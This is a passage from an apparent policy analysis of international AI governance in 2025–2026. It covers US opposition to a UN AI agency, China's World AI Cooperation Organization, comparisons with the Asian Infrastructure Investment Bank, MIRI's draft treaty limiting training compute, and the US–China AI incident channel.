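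Some of the people with the most to lose from slower development disagree with the administration. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios himself named a lack of public trust as one of two main limits on American adoption of AI, and credible outside testing might help earn that trust. The innovation argument is also much stronger against some functions of an agency than others, because licensing could delay models while a yearly scientific report could not.

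A third objection concerns the UN itself. Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States before the February vote, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence" and complained that the selection of its members was not transparent. Guterres replied that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies. Even the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute friendly to the UN, conceded part of the objection about competence, observing that diplomats designed many of the UN's deliberative processes in the era of telegrams. But doubts about the UN are a reason to build an agency elsewhere, and they do not explain why the administration also objects to governance outside the UN.

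The administration's fear of rivals is part of the explanation. Lovelace said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 raised the same concern about the Chinese Communist Party. Ukraine had a similar concern and abstained in the February vote because the Panel includes a Russian expert. The risk of such influence seems small for an assessment body, since the Panel has only two members from China and two from the United States. It would be much larger for an inspectorate, because inspectors could see how leading American companies train their models and might pass on what they learn.

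CSIS answered that American absence makes the problem worse, because China appears ready to take the lead instead. The administration would probably respond that American participation would lend legitimacy to an organization in which the United States could still lose every vote. Both points may be true, and which matters more depends on the voting rules. A sponsor can negotiate those rules before it joins, while a state that refuses has to accept whatever rules the others write.

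Finally, the administration says that partnerships would work better than a central agency. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced support for countries that buy American AI, including financing from several US agencies, an initiative to fit local companies into American systems, and a new branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers. CSIS reads the wider strategy as an attempt to set standards by spreading American technology. If most countries use American chips and models, American practices become the global standard without a treaty.

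Partnerships mainly cover one of the functions an agency might perform, the distribution of benefits. They may do that faster than a UN fund that still depends on voluntary contributions. But they give the partner no right to inspect the supplier, and the supplier can change its mind. In June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for close European allies. In September France's president, Emmanuel Macron, urged a "coalition of the independents" to build a shared model so that its members would not become vassals of either superpower.

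Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. In his 2025 speech Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and Trump has called it a hoax. In the earlier worked example, state A paid for the whole agency because it gained 120 from having one. An administration that thinks the danger is imaginary would put its own gain near zero, or below zero if it also expects the agency to slow its companies. It then has no reason to sponsor the agency, however rich the country is, which also fits Krasner's account of the United States between the world wars.

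### How a refusal can block an agency

A refusing great power can interfere at every stage of an agency's life, but more effectively at some stages than others. At the founding stage, how much it can block depends on the decision rule. The G20 acts by consensus, so one member can stop any proposal. The General Assembly decides by majority, or by two-thirds on important questions, and no state has a veto, so the United States could lose a vote there by 117 to 2. States that negotiate a treaty among themselves do not need American consent.

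A US refusal would also raise costs for the other members. The UN assesses the United States for 22 percent of its regular budget. If a new agency divided its costs on the same scale and the United States stayed out, the other members would have to cover that 22 percent, so each would pay about 28 percent more. Rich members could absorb the increase for a small secretariat, but for an agency that tests frontier models, it might add a lot to a bill that some parliaments already dislike.

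The Scientific Panel is vulnerable in a different way, through its funding. It has to rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary donations, which is why Guterres asked governments for resources in the same debate in which Kratsios announced the refusal. The United States does not need to cut off the Panel specifically, because withholding or delaying its general UN dues leaves every UN body with less cash.

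The United States can also reward other governments that stay out of the agency, with technology, financing or military cooperation, and punish those that join. It has already used tariffs and other measures to press the European Union to relax digital rules that American companies oppose. Even so, American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the Panel. Canada was among some 20 countries that called for stronger oversight of AI on the day Trump spoke, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

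Governments risked almost nothing by voting for a panel, so we can't infer from those acts what allies would do if they had more to lose. A government that refused to import an uncertified American model could lose access to the best technology and perhaps start a trade dispute. The United Kingdom, which announced an AI defense partnership with the United States at the same General Assembly, has something to lose. Allies will probably join an agency that assesses and advises, but may hesitate to join one that restricts American products.

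A US refusal does the most damage by restricting access to developers. Evaluators need access to models, and American companies own some of the leading ones. Those companies may be willing to help, as Amodei's essay suggests, but their government can overrule them, and the June ban shows that it can do so quickly. Trump has also warned AI companies of the "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" his administration has over them, and singled out Amodei by name. A company under that threat may hesitate to open its models to foreign inspectors. An agency could still test models that are freely downloadable or on sale in its members' markets, but a lot of the risk arises earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally.

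The United States has a legal veto at the last stage, enforcement. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can block the response. An AI agency built on the same pattern could not punish American or Chinese violations. The Council has struggled even to speak about AI. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, only four of its fifteen members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December 2025. Russia is also an obstacle there, because it has long argued that the Council would duplicate work done elsewhere.

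The refusal has not stopped less ambitious work. The General Assembly appointed the Panel, whose members include two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The Panel has since published its preliminary report and a brief on misaligned AI agents, and the Global Dialogue has held its first session. In September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting on the safety of the most capable AI systems. No member could veto the meeting because the veto doesn't apply to procedural decisions such as what to discuss. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in that year's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, also told reporters that he had discussed a new AI safety organization with his foreign counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

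Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that created the Panel. This goes against the claim that only a great power can found an AI body, at least if China's support for the Panel does not count as sponsorship. But these bodies study and discuss, and neither activity requires anything that only the United States can provide.

### One administration or the American state

The refusal may be specific to Trump's second administration, in which case founders could wait for the next one or leave a seat open for the United States. The record before 2025 supports that view. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and welcomed the G20's, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under Biden it supported the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The clearest evidence is that the United States changed its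 vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025, after a change of government, though the subject was almost the same.

Yet none of those earlier steps gave an international body the right to inspect an American company. Most were statements of principle. The Council of Europe's treaty binds the states that ratify it but has no inspectorate. American governments of both parties have supported international cooperation on AI, but it is unclear from this record whether any of them would have accepted a central agency with powers.

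On 23 September 2025, the day before Kratsios's speech, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, and would develop an AI system to verify compliance. The offer suggests that even this administration can accept international verification in some fields, particularly when it leads the effort and AI is used for the checking rather than subject to it. But in 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft protocol that would have allowed inspections under the same treaty, partly because they could have exposed companies' trade secrets. AI developers would raise the same concern about inspections, which might well persuade a later president to refuse them.

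Congress can change US policy only somewhat. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They can hold hearings, put money for international bodies into spending bills and try to require American companies to disclose safety tests, although Trump can veto their bills. They cannot order Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, to vote for a UN resolution or sign a treaty.

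A treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which means a substantial number of Republican votes. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although the United States had been the first country to sign it. Congress can approve membership of more modest organizations by a joint resolution, which needs only ordinary majorities, as it did for the World Health Organization in 1948. A future president might use that route to join an agency that writes standards or compares test results, but an agreement to allow foreign inspectors into American data centers would almost certainly need the two-thirds vote.

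American opposition to a scientific panel looks like the policy of one administration, but reluctance to accept inspections would probably outlast that administration. Founders who want the United States to join later could write a charter that separates the two commitments, so that a new administration could take part in assessment and standards without first asking the Senate to approve inspections.

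## China as sponsor of the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has sponsored an international AI organization, which the United States refuses to do. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), offered it a headquarters, recruited members and ratified the founding treaty before any other state. WAICO is therefore the best test so far of whether a willing great power is enough. China went from a proposal to a signed treaty in less than a year, but nearly all of WAICO's members are developing countries, and none of its stated tasks would restrain an AI developer.

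### From a speech to a treaty

China began preparing well before the United States withdrew from AI governance. In October 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which it asked states to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad (The Next Web, *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI, development and sovereignty (Basu, *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, 2026). China and Zambia also lead a group of states at the UN that promotes AI training and infrastructure in poorer countries.

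Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He presented it with a 13-point action plan for AI governance. Basu found that the proposal gave little logistical and administrative detail. President Xi Jinping promoted it again that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. The United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

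Representatives of 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while diplomats in China represented the other six, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, the agreement had 38 signatories.

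China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua also reported that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said three days later that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to turn WAICO into a functioning organization. He still gave the number of founding members as 38, so recruitment may have slowed after the first month, although states that join later might not count as founders. The other signatories have yet to decide whether to ratify, which will require parliamentary time in some countries and perhaps money.

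### What the agreement creates

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes. It officially aims to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

The organization's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standardization in China. Any state may become a member. The Council can set up working groups and subsidiary bodies, and can admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organizations as observers. SESEC lists three priorities for the organization: building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need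 AI applications with those that can supply them, and supporting the UN.

The RCC, a joint body of communications agencies from several former Soviet states, describes the work more technically. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. Harmonizing standards is the part of the mandate closest to governance in the ordinary sense, since a common standard can determine which products a government buys.

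A month after the signing, it was still unclear who would fund WAICO and how its members would vote. SESEC reported that the organization was finalizing its leadership and governance. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how it would work or who would fund it. The voting rules and funding will greatly affect how much influence China has as by far the largest member. If each state has one vote and the Council decides by majority, the smaller members could outvote China. If votes follow contributions, or the Council needs consensus, China could block anything it disliked. Even under equal voting, a Secretariat that depends on Chinese money would find it hard to act against China's wishes.

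### Who joined and who stayed out

Of the first 37 members, SESEC counts 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). A Chinese research center estimated that together they have nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone accounts for much of that. Several members have regional influence, such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.

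No member of the G7 or the European Union is on the list. South Korea and Australia are also missing, which is unsurprising for allies of the United States. The absence of India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico is more of a problem for China, because it presents WAICO as the developing countries' organization. Thailand is missing too, although its prime minister spoke at the conference in Shanghai. Chinese officials hope to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

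Ten of WAICO's 29 original signatories were African, but experts at an early closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized wrongly said that it had few African participants. They were right that it had no Western members, and they considered it more about appearances than clear commitments.

China is also the only member that develops frontier AI. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. WAICO has no right to inspect China's large data centers, and even if it could inspect all of them, it would see only a small part of the world's frontier development.

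Joining WAICO does not always mean choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO treaty weeks after it joined the American-led Pax Silica, and its president then offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia. To discourage this kind of double membership, the US State Department drafted a letter to 35 governments warning them against joining "duplicative initiatives". The letter did not name China or WAICO, and in August the department had not yet sent it, according to The Next Web.

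### China's case

China argues first that developing countries have too little say in AI governance. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese state newspaper, complained that this governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly underrepresents developing countries. The UN Advisory Body found that 118 states took part in none of the seven initiatives it examined, which supports the last point. Guterres similarly said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

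However, the value of a seat depends on what the organization decides. Ethiopia can help decide what WAICO's training programs teach, and perhaps which technical standards its members adopt, but it gains no influence over how American companies test their models. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's government described membership mainly as a commitment to digital transformation and technology cooperation, which WAICO is better placed to help with.

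Capacity building is also what most governments want. During the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank it first, while most other groups put safety first. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centers with regional blocs such as the African Union and ASEAN, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer is small, at 1,000 places a year, or seven to eight for each of the 134 states in the Group of 77. That could help a ministry that has no AI specialists, but it would not give a country the staff to evaluate frontier models.

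Models are a much larger contribution. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. By August it was in the top three of one performance index and cost much less to run than the leading American models, according to Chatham House. CEIAS quotes Blablová's view that China may now look like the more stable and predictable partner after rapid changes in American policy.

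Open weights also reduce a user's dependence on the supplier. An American company can cut off a foreign customer that reaches its model over the internet, but a ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever China decides later. But the ministry may not get the next version. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. The economist Alicia García Herrero warned in the CEIAS collection that companies that give their models away and compete fiercely on price may lack the money to keep up.

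### Why China wants the UN at the center

China's 2025 action plan calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance, and supporting the UN is one of WAICO's priorities. Founding WAICO outside the UN seems inconsistent with this, but China says the new organization carries out what UN members have already agreed, including the 2024 Global Digital Compact, which led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Guterres, who had his own reasons to welcome a rich government that was not attacking the UN, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative.

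A UN-centered system would also suit China's interests. Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, and China has spent decades building support among them, so it would have many friendly votes. Its veto in the Security Council would protect it from enforcement. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organization that defends freedom of expression, observed in the CEIAS collection that China favors the parts of the UN system where governments make the decisions over those where companies and civil society also take part. China would therefore face fewer critics in a UN-centered system.

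Basu expected WAICO to be a kind of caucus, where members agree on positions before they take them to the UN. Its 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, so they could shape a text early but would need votes from many other governments to pass it.

A vote in November 2026 gives some idea of how many other governments might follow. Russia, a founding member of WAICO, introduced a draft resolution on AI in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. At least 41 of the governments that voted in favor were not WAICO members. But a larger number, 104, voted against it or abstained.

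The General Assembly had appointed the UN's Scientific Panel nine months earlier by 117 votes to 2. The United States opposed both texts, but its European allies supported the Panel, so their objections in November were not simply to AI work at the UN. The comparison is limited because the two texts did different things and many governments avoid voting with Russia while its war in Ukraine continues. China might have won more votes with a text of its own, as it did in 2024, when its resolution passed by consensus. Still, the result suggests that a proposal from China's side of the dispute can win a UN vote without the broad support a central agency would need.

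### Influence without inspectors

The most common criticism is that WAICO will spread Chinese rules. Caster argued that institutions gradually determine what counts as good practice by training officials, setting technical standards and building lasting networks. WAICO could make China's approach to AI seem normal even if it never replaces another organization. For Caster, that approach means state control of information with little regard for human rights. Basu gave the example of a Chinese company's model that might censor content about the right to protest wherever a government deployed it.

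Several considerations weaken this concern. Anyone with enough skill can modify an open-weight model, for example to remove censorship, although the governments that most need WAICO's training are the least able to do so. The United States also tries to set standards by exporting its technology. Governments that buy Chinese products do not necessarily adopt Chinese politics. Based on a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet rules, Basu judged that developing countries were unlikely to agree fully with the two countries' vision, because they prefer to deal with several powers at once. Caster described China's leadership of AI governance as still more aspiration than impact.

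Blablová thought WAICO mostly grouped together projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that standards would spread through Chinese models and infrastructure more than through written rules. If she is right, the organization adds little at first. It might add more later, because a Secretariat could compare results across countries, and members could complain together when a project failed.

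Critics who care mainly about safety object instead that WAICO does not restrain anyone. Its stated priorities do not include inspecting data centers or penalizing states that ignore a standard. Such powers would be hard to reconcile with China's position that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own technological paths. The Trump administration also appeals to sovereignty, so the two frontier AI states share one of the main objections to an inspectorate.

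China could answer that no other organization has such powers either, and that a body that demanded them would have attracted few members. Stone, Slantchev and London's model predicts the same trade-off between breadth of membership and commitment. WAICO asked for little and had 38 signatories within about a month. It is less clear that it could demand more later, because governments that joined for training and cheap models never agreed to open their data centers.

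### What WAICO could centralize

Distributing benefits is the function WAICO is best equipped to take over. China already has the models, training programs and regional centers, and could move more of this work into WAICO's Secretariat. That would count as centralization only if the members, not Chinese ministries, decided where the help went. For now, the main promises are China's own, and Xi announced them himself.

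Members could also agree on standards, such as how AI systems exchange data or what a government should test before it buys one, and 38 governments that apply the same rule make a sizable market. But frontier developers in the United States could ignore a WAICO standard wherever they have few customers. Experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion also thought that the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents, which would leave countries between them with two sets of rules.

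WAICO has so far missed an opportunity to evaluate AI models. Anyone can download most leading Chinese models, so WAICO could test them without the developers' permission or special access. Blablová noted studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to manipulate into unsafe behavior than comparable Western ones, and she suggested that WAICO could make AI safer by encouraging stricter tests. But tests of downloadable models would come after release, when nobody can recall the copies people already have. Testing before release would require the companies' cooperation, which the Chinese government could order.

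WAICO does not appear to attempt the remaining functions. The UN's panel handles scientific assessment, and a second panel in Shanghai would only duplicate its work. Inspection and enforcement would need new treaty commitments, first of all from China. If China let WAICO inspectors into its own data centers, other states would have much stronger evidence that it wants a real agency, and the United States would find it harder to dismiss the organization as a tool of influence. Chinese officials have promised to share AI, but they have not offered to open their data centers to inspection.

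### Why American allies joined China's bank

China has persuaded US allies to join a new organization before. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013 to lend money for roads, power stations and similar projects. The Obama administration discouraged allies from joining, arguing that the bank's environmental and social standards might be weak. In March 2015 the United Kingdom announced that it would join anyway. Germany, France and Italy followed within days, and Australia and South Korea soon after. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members. Among the largest Western-aligned economies, only the United States and Japan refused to join, though Canada did not join until later.

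| | AIIB | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 57 | 38 |
| G7 members that joined | United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy; Canada later | None among the first 37 |
| China's main contribution | Almost $30 billion of the $100 billion in capital | Training, cooperation centers, open models |
| What a state gains by joining | Loans for its projects, a vote and a share of board seats | A say in programs and standards |
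| What a state can get without joining | Little of the lending | Open models and much of the training |

Each member of the bank subscribes to part of its capital and gets more votes for a larger subscription. China received about 26 percent of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 75 percent. European governments could still count on some influence over lending rules, and they saw commercial advantages in good relations with China. They also had a reason not to wait, because the deadline for becoming a founding member was the end of March 2015. The bank lent mainly to its members.

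WAICO offers its members little that outsiders cannot already get. A German company or a Nigerian ministry can download Kimi K3 today, whether or not its government joins. China has also offered training places to developing countries in general, through forums such as the African Union. This openness makes Chinese AI attractive, but it gives countries less reason to join WAICO. China could reserve some benefits for members, such as cheap computing power or early access to models, but that would weaken its claim to be making AI available to everyone.

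Familiar rules also helped the bank. China hired a retired World Bank lawyer to help draft the charter, and some of the first loans went to projects financed jointly with the World Bank and other lenders. Governments already knew how a development bank works and what to ask of it. Nobody has run an international AI agency, so a cautious finance ministry has nothing comparable to judge WAICO against, and WAICO's members have no established safety rules to copy.

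Joining the World AI Cooperation Organization is riskier for American allies than joining the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank was in 2015. The United States mostly complained then, but today it is readier to put pressure on allies through tariffs and access to American AI models. AI also matters more to armies and intelligence services than road building does, so an ally's participation in a Chinese organization is harder to defend at home. Even participation in the bank became hard to defend in Canada, which froze its participation in 2023 after the bank's former head of communications, a Canadian, alleged that the Chinese Communist Party dominated it. The bank denied this.

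The bank's history shows that American opposition alone does not keep allies out of an organization that China founds. They joined when membership brought them money, votes and influence they could not get from outside. India, which is not a US treaty ally and often disagrees with China, became the bank's second-largest shareholder and one of its main borrowers, but it has so far stayed out of WAICO.

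### Rival organizations

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane named this kind of competition in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). They observed that states and other groups that dislike an international institution often use a different one to challenge its rules or mission, rather than abandon international cooperation. Morse and Keohane call it regime shifting when challengers move the issue to an existing body where they have more influence, and competitive regime creation when they found a new one. Challengers usually do either when they cannot change the original institution from within and have a credible alternative outside it.

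The AIIB fits the second pattern well. China had far less influence in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) than the size of its economy suggested. Governments had agreed in 2010 to increase China's share of IMF votes, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. By then China had money to lend and a charter for the AIIB that 57 states had agreed on.

WAICO fits less well, because there is no central AI agency for it to challenge. SESEC describes it as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the OECD's AI principles and has mostly rich members. China did not write those principles and, as a non-member, could hardly have changed them from inside. By contrast, China acts more like a supporter of the UN that wants extra influence. The United States has done something similar with Pax Silica, whose agenda it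 sets.

Competition of this kind can help smaller states get better training and technology. Kazakhstan gets offers from both sides, so each great power has a reason to improve its own. Rivalry might also push China to give WAICO's members a real vote, because China needs to show that the organization is more than an extension of its foreign ministry.

The same competition is damaging where safety depends on common limits. A state that finds one group's rules too strict can move toward the other, and each great power will hesitate to impose strict rules on partners it is trying to attract. China also has little reason to accept inspections through WAICO while the United States accepts none, because they would burden Chinese developers but not their American rivals, and adding members from the developing world would not change that.

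## The view that the United States and China must act together

The United States and China, the two frontier AI states, each have good reason to refuse limits on their AI developers while the other accepts none. If this is the main obstacle to an agency, they would have to sponsor it together, or at least agree on its rules before it could do much. This argument applies to limits on frontier development, not to tasks such as scientific assessment.

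### Drezner's theory

The political scientist Daniel Drezner made the general case in *All Politics Is Global* (2007), a book about why governments agree on common rules for some industries and not for others. He argued that the states with the largest markets still decide what happens, and that agreement among them is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. Many writers at the time thought instead that globalization was shifting power from states to companies and campaign groups.

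He reasons that if two countries adopt the same rules, companies can sell the same product in both, but at least one country has to rewrite its laws and its companies have to adapt. Every government would therefore prefer that the others adapt. A government with a huge home market can wait, while companies from a small country need access to that market and usually accept its rules. Smaller states can choose between great powers that disagree, but they have few other places to sell when the great powers agree.

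Drezner expected four outcomes, depending on how far the great powers agree with each other and with everyone else.

| | Other states want much the same as a great power | Other states want something different |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers agree | Harmonized standards: nearly everyone adopts the same rules | Club standards: the great powers write rules in a small body and press others to follow |
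| Great powers disagree | Rival standards: each great power gathers a coalition around its own rules | Sham standards: governments sign a common text that nobody enforces |

International finance was his main example of club standards, because rich countries wrote the rules in small bodies and then pressed other countries to adopt them. The United States and the European Union backed rival standards for genetically modified food.

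AI governance already shows signs of the outcomes in the table's bottom row. Separate American and Chinese standards for AI agents would be rival standards, and the G20's nonbinding Carolina Principles resemble a sham standard. An agency that limited frontier development would probably begin as a club, because many governments care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it.

Drezner's theory supports the US-China view less directly than it seems to. His great powers were the United States and the European Union, which he chose for the size of their markets. By that measure, Europe would still count in any negotiation over AI products. Limits on training depend instead on who has authority over the developers and their data centers, and for those limits the weakest-link argument is a better reason to focus on Washington and Beijing. Agreement among great powers also doesn't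 guarantee good rules. The largest economies had agreed on bank capital standards well before the 2008 financial crisis.

### A treaty led by two rivals

The most detailed plan for joint leadership is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, published this draft in November 2025. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's researchers believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

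The case for starting with the United States and China rests on two estimates. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both stopped but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two states could gain some time together, but they would have to bring in or stop all the others to make the halt last.

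The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. MIRI wants few decision-makers so that they can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks.

The main restriction is on training. The draft measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

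| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the draft would allow. People could still use existing AI systems. Better algorithms get more out of the same computation, so models trained below the limit would keep improving. For this reason, the draft also prohibits research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

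To enforce the limits, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones and monitor their use. The United States and China could also check on each other independently. MIRI expects nearly all other states to join, some reluctantly, because of the two countries' influence and because members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition could disrupt a project approaching superintelligence.

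China has more reason than the United States to want fast inspections, because it has no lead to protect it if the other side cheats. Suppose China is six months behind, both countries stop, and inspectors need two months to discover a secret project. If China cheats, the United States finds out while it is still at least four months ahead. If the United States cheats, its lead grows to as much as eight months before China finds out. The United States would lose its margin of safety if China caught up, which is a reason for Washington to negotiate early.

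MIRI acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead and be costly for industry, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. It also concedes that the political will does not yet exist. The draft is useful mainly because it describes what joint sponsorship would require if the two governments changed their minds.

### Allies against a common threat

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that a defensive military coalition is a better analogy for AI treaties than the usual one, nuclear non-proliferation, because it explains why rivals might accept a burdensome agreement. The Soviet Union fought beside the Western Allies against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI thinks states would likewise put their rivalry aside if they saw superintelligence as a threat of that size.

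MIRI wants to stop anyone, including the two superpowers, from building superintelligence. Non-proliferation, by contrast, tries to keep a dangerous technology away from additional states or terrorists, and the nuclear treaty let the five states that already had the weapons keep them. MIRI doubts that deterrence would work, because some powerful people would pursue superintelligence whatever the risk. It sees the halt as temporary. A coalition on AI would use the time to solve the problems that had made the halt necessary, much as the Allies planned the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods while they were still fighting.

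The comparison makes the bargain look fairer to other states, since the leading countries would give up more than anyone else. But it gives less reason to expect the bargain to last. China's civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat, and the alliance between the Soviet Union and the West fell apart within a few years. MIRI's proposed halt might have to continue for decades. Wartime allies could see the enemy they were cooperating against, but a successful halt would leave no such visible threat, and governments might begin to question why they were still accepting its limits.

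MIRI notes that people could object that the threat is not clear, external or possible to defeat. In the scenario it finds plausible, one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Neither government is close to that. In September 2026, Trump and Xi rejected calls from American technology companies to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

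### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described something more specific, a protocol for AI safety. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the United States could hold these talks because it was "in the lead".

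Preparatory talks followed in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips and that China did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced the results. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two commitments on AI:

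- a communication channel for AI-related incidents
- a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November

Neither commitment limits AI models, chips or developers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. It describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

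The two sides describe the same agreement differently. The White House said the presidents had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), while Xinhua's announcement used the ordinary name. China presents the dialogue as part of a stable relationship in which two major powers can jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Bessent has emphasized warnings and testing. On 10 November he said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This is close to one function of an AI agency, although his government firmly rejects the idea of one.

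Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen observed that neither side had explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

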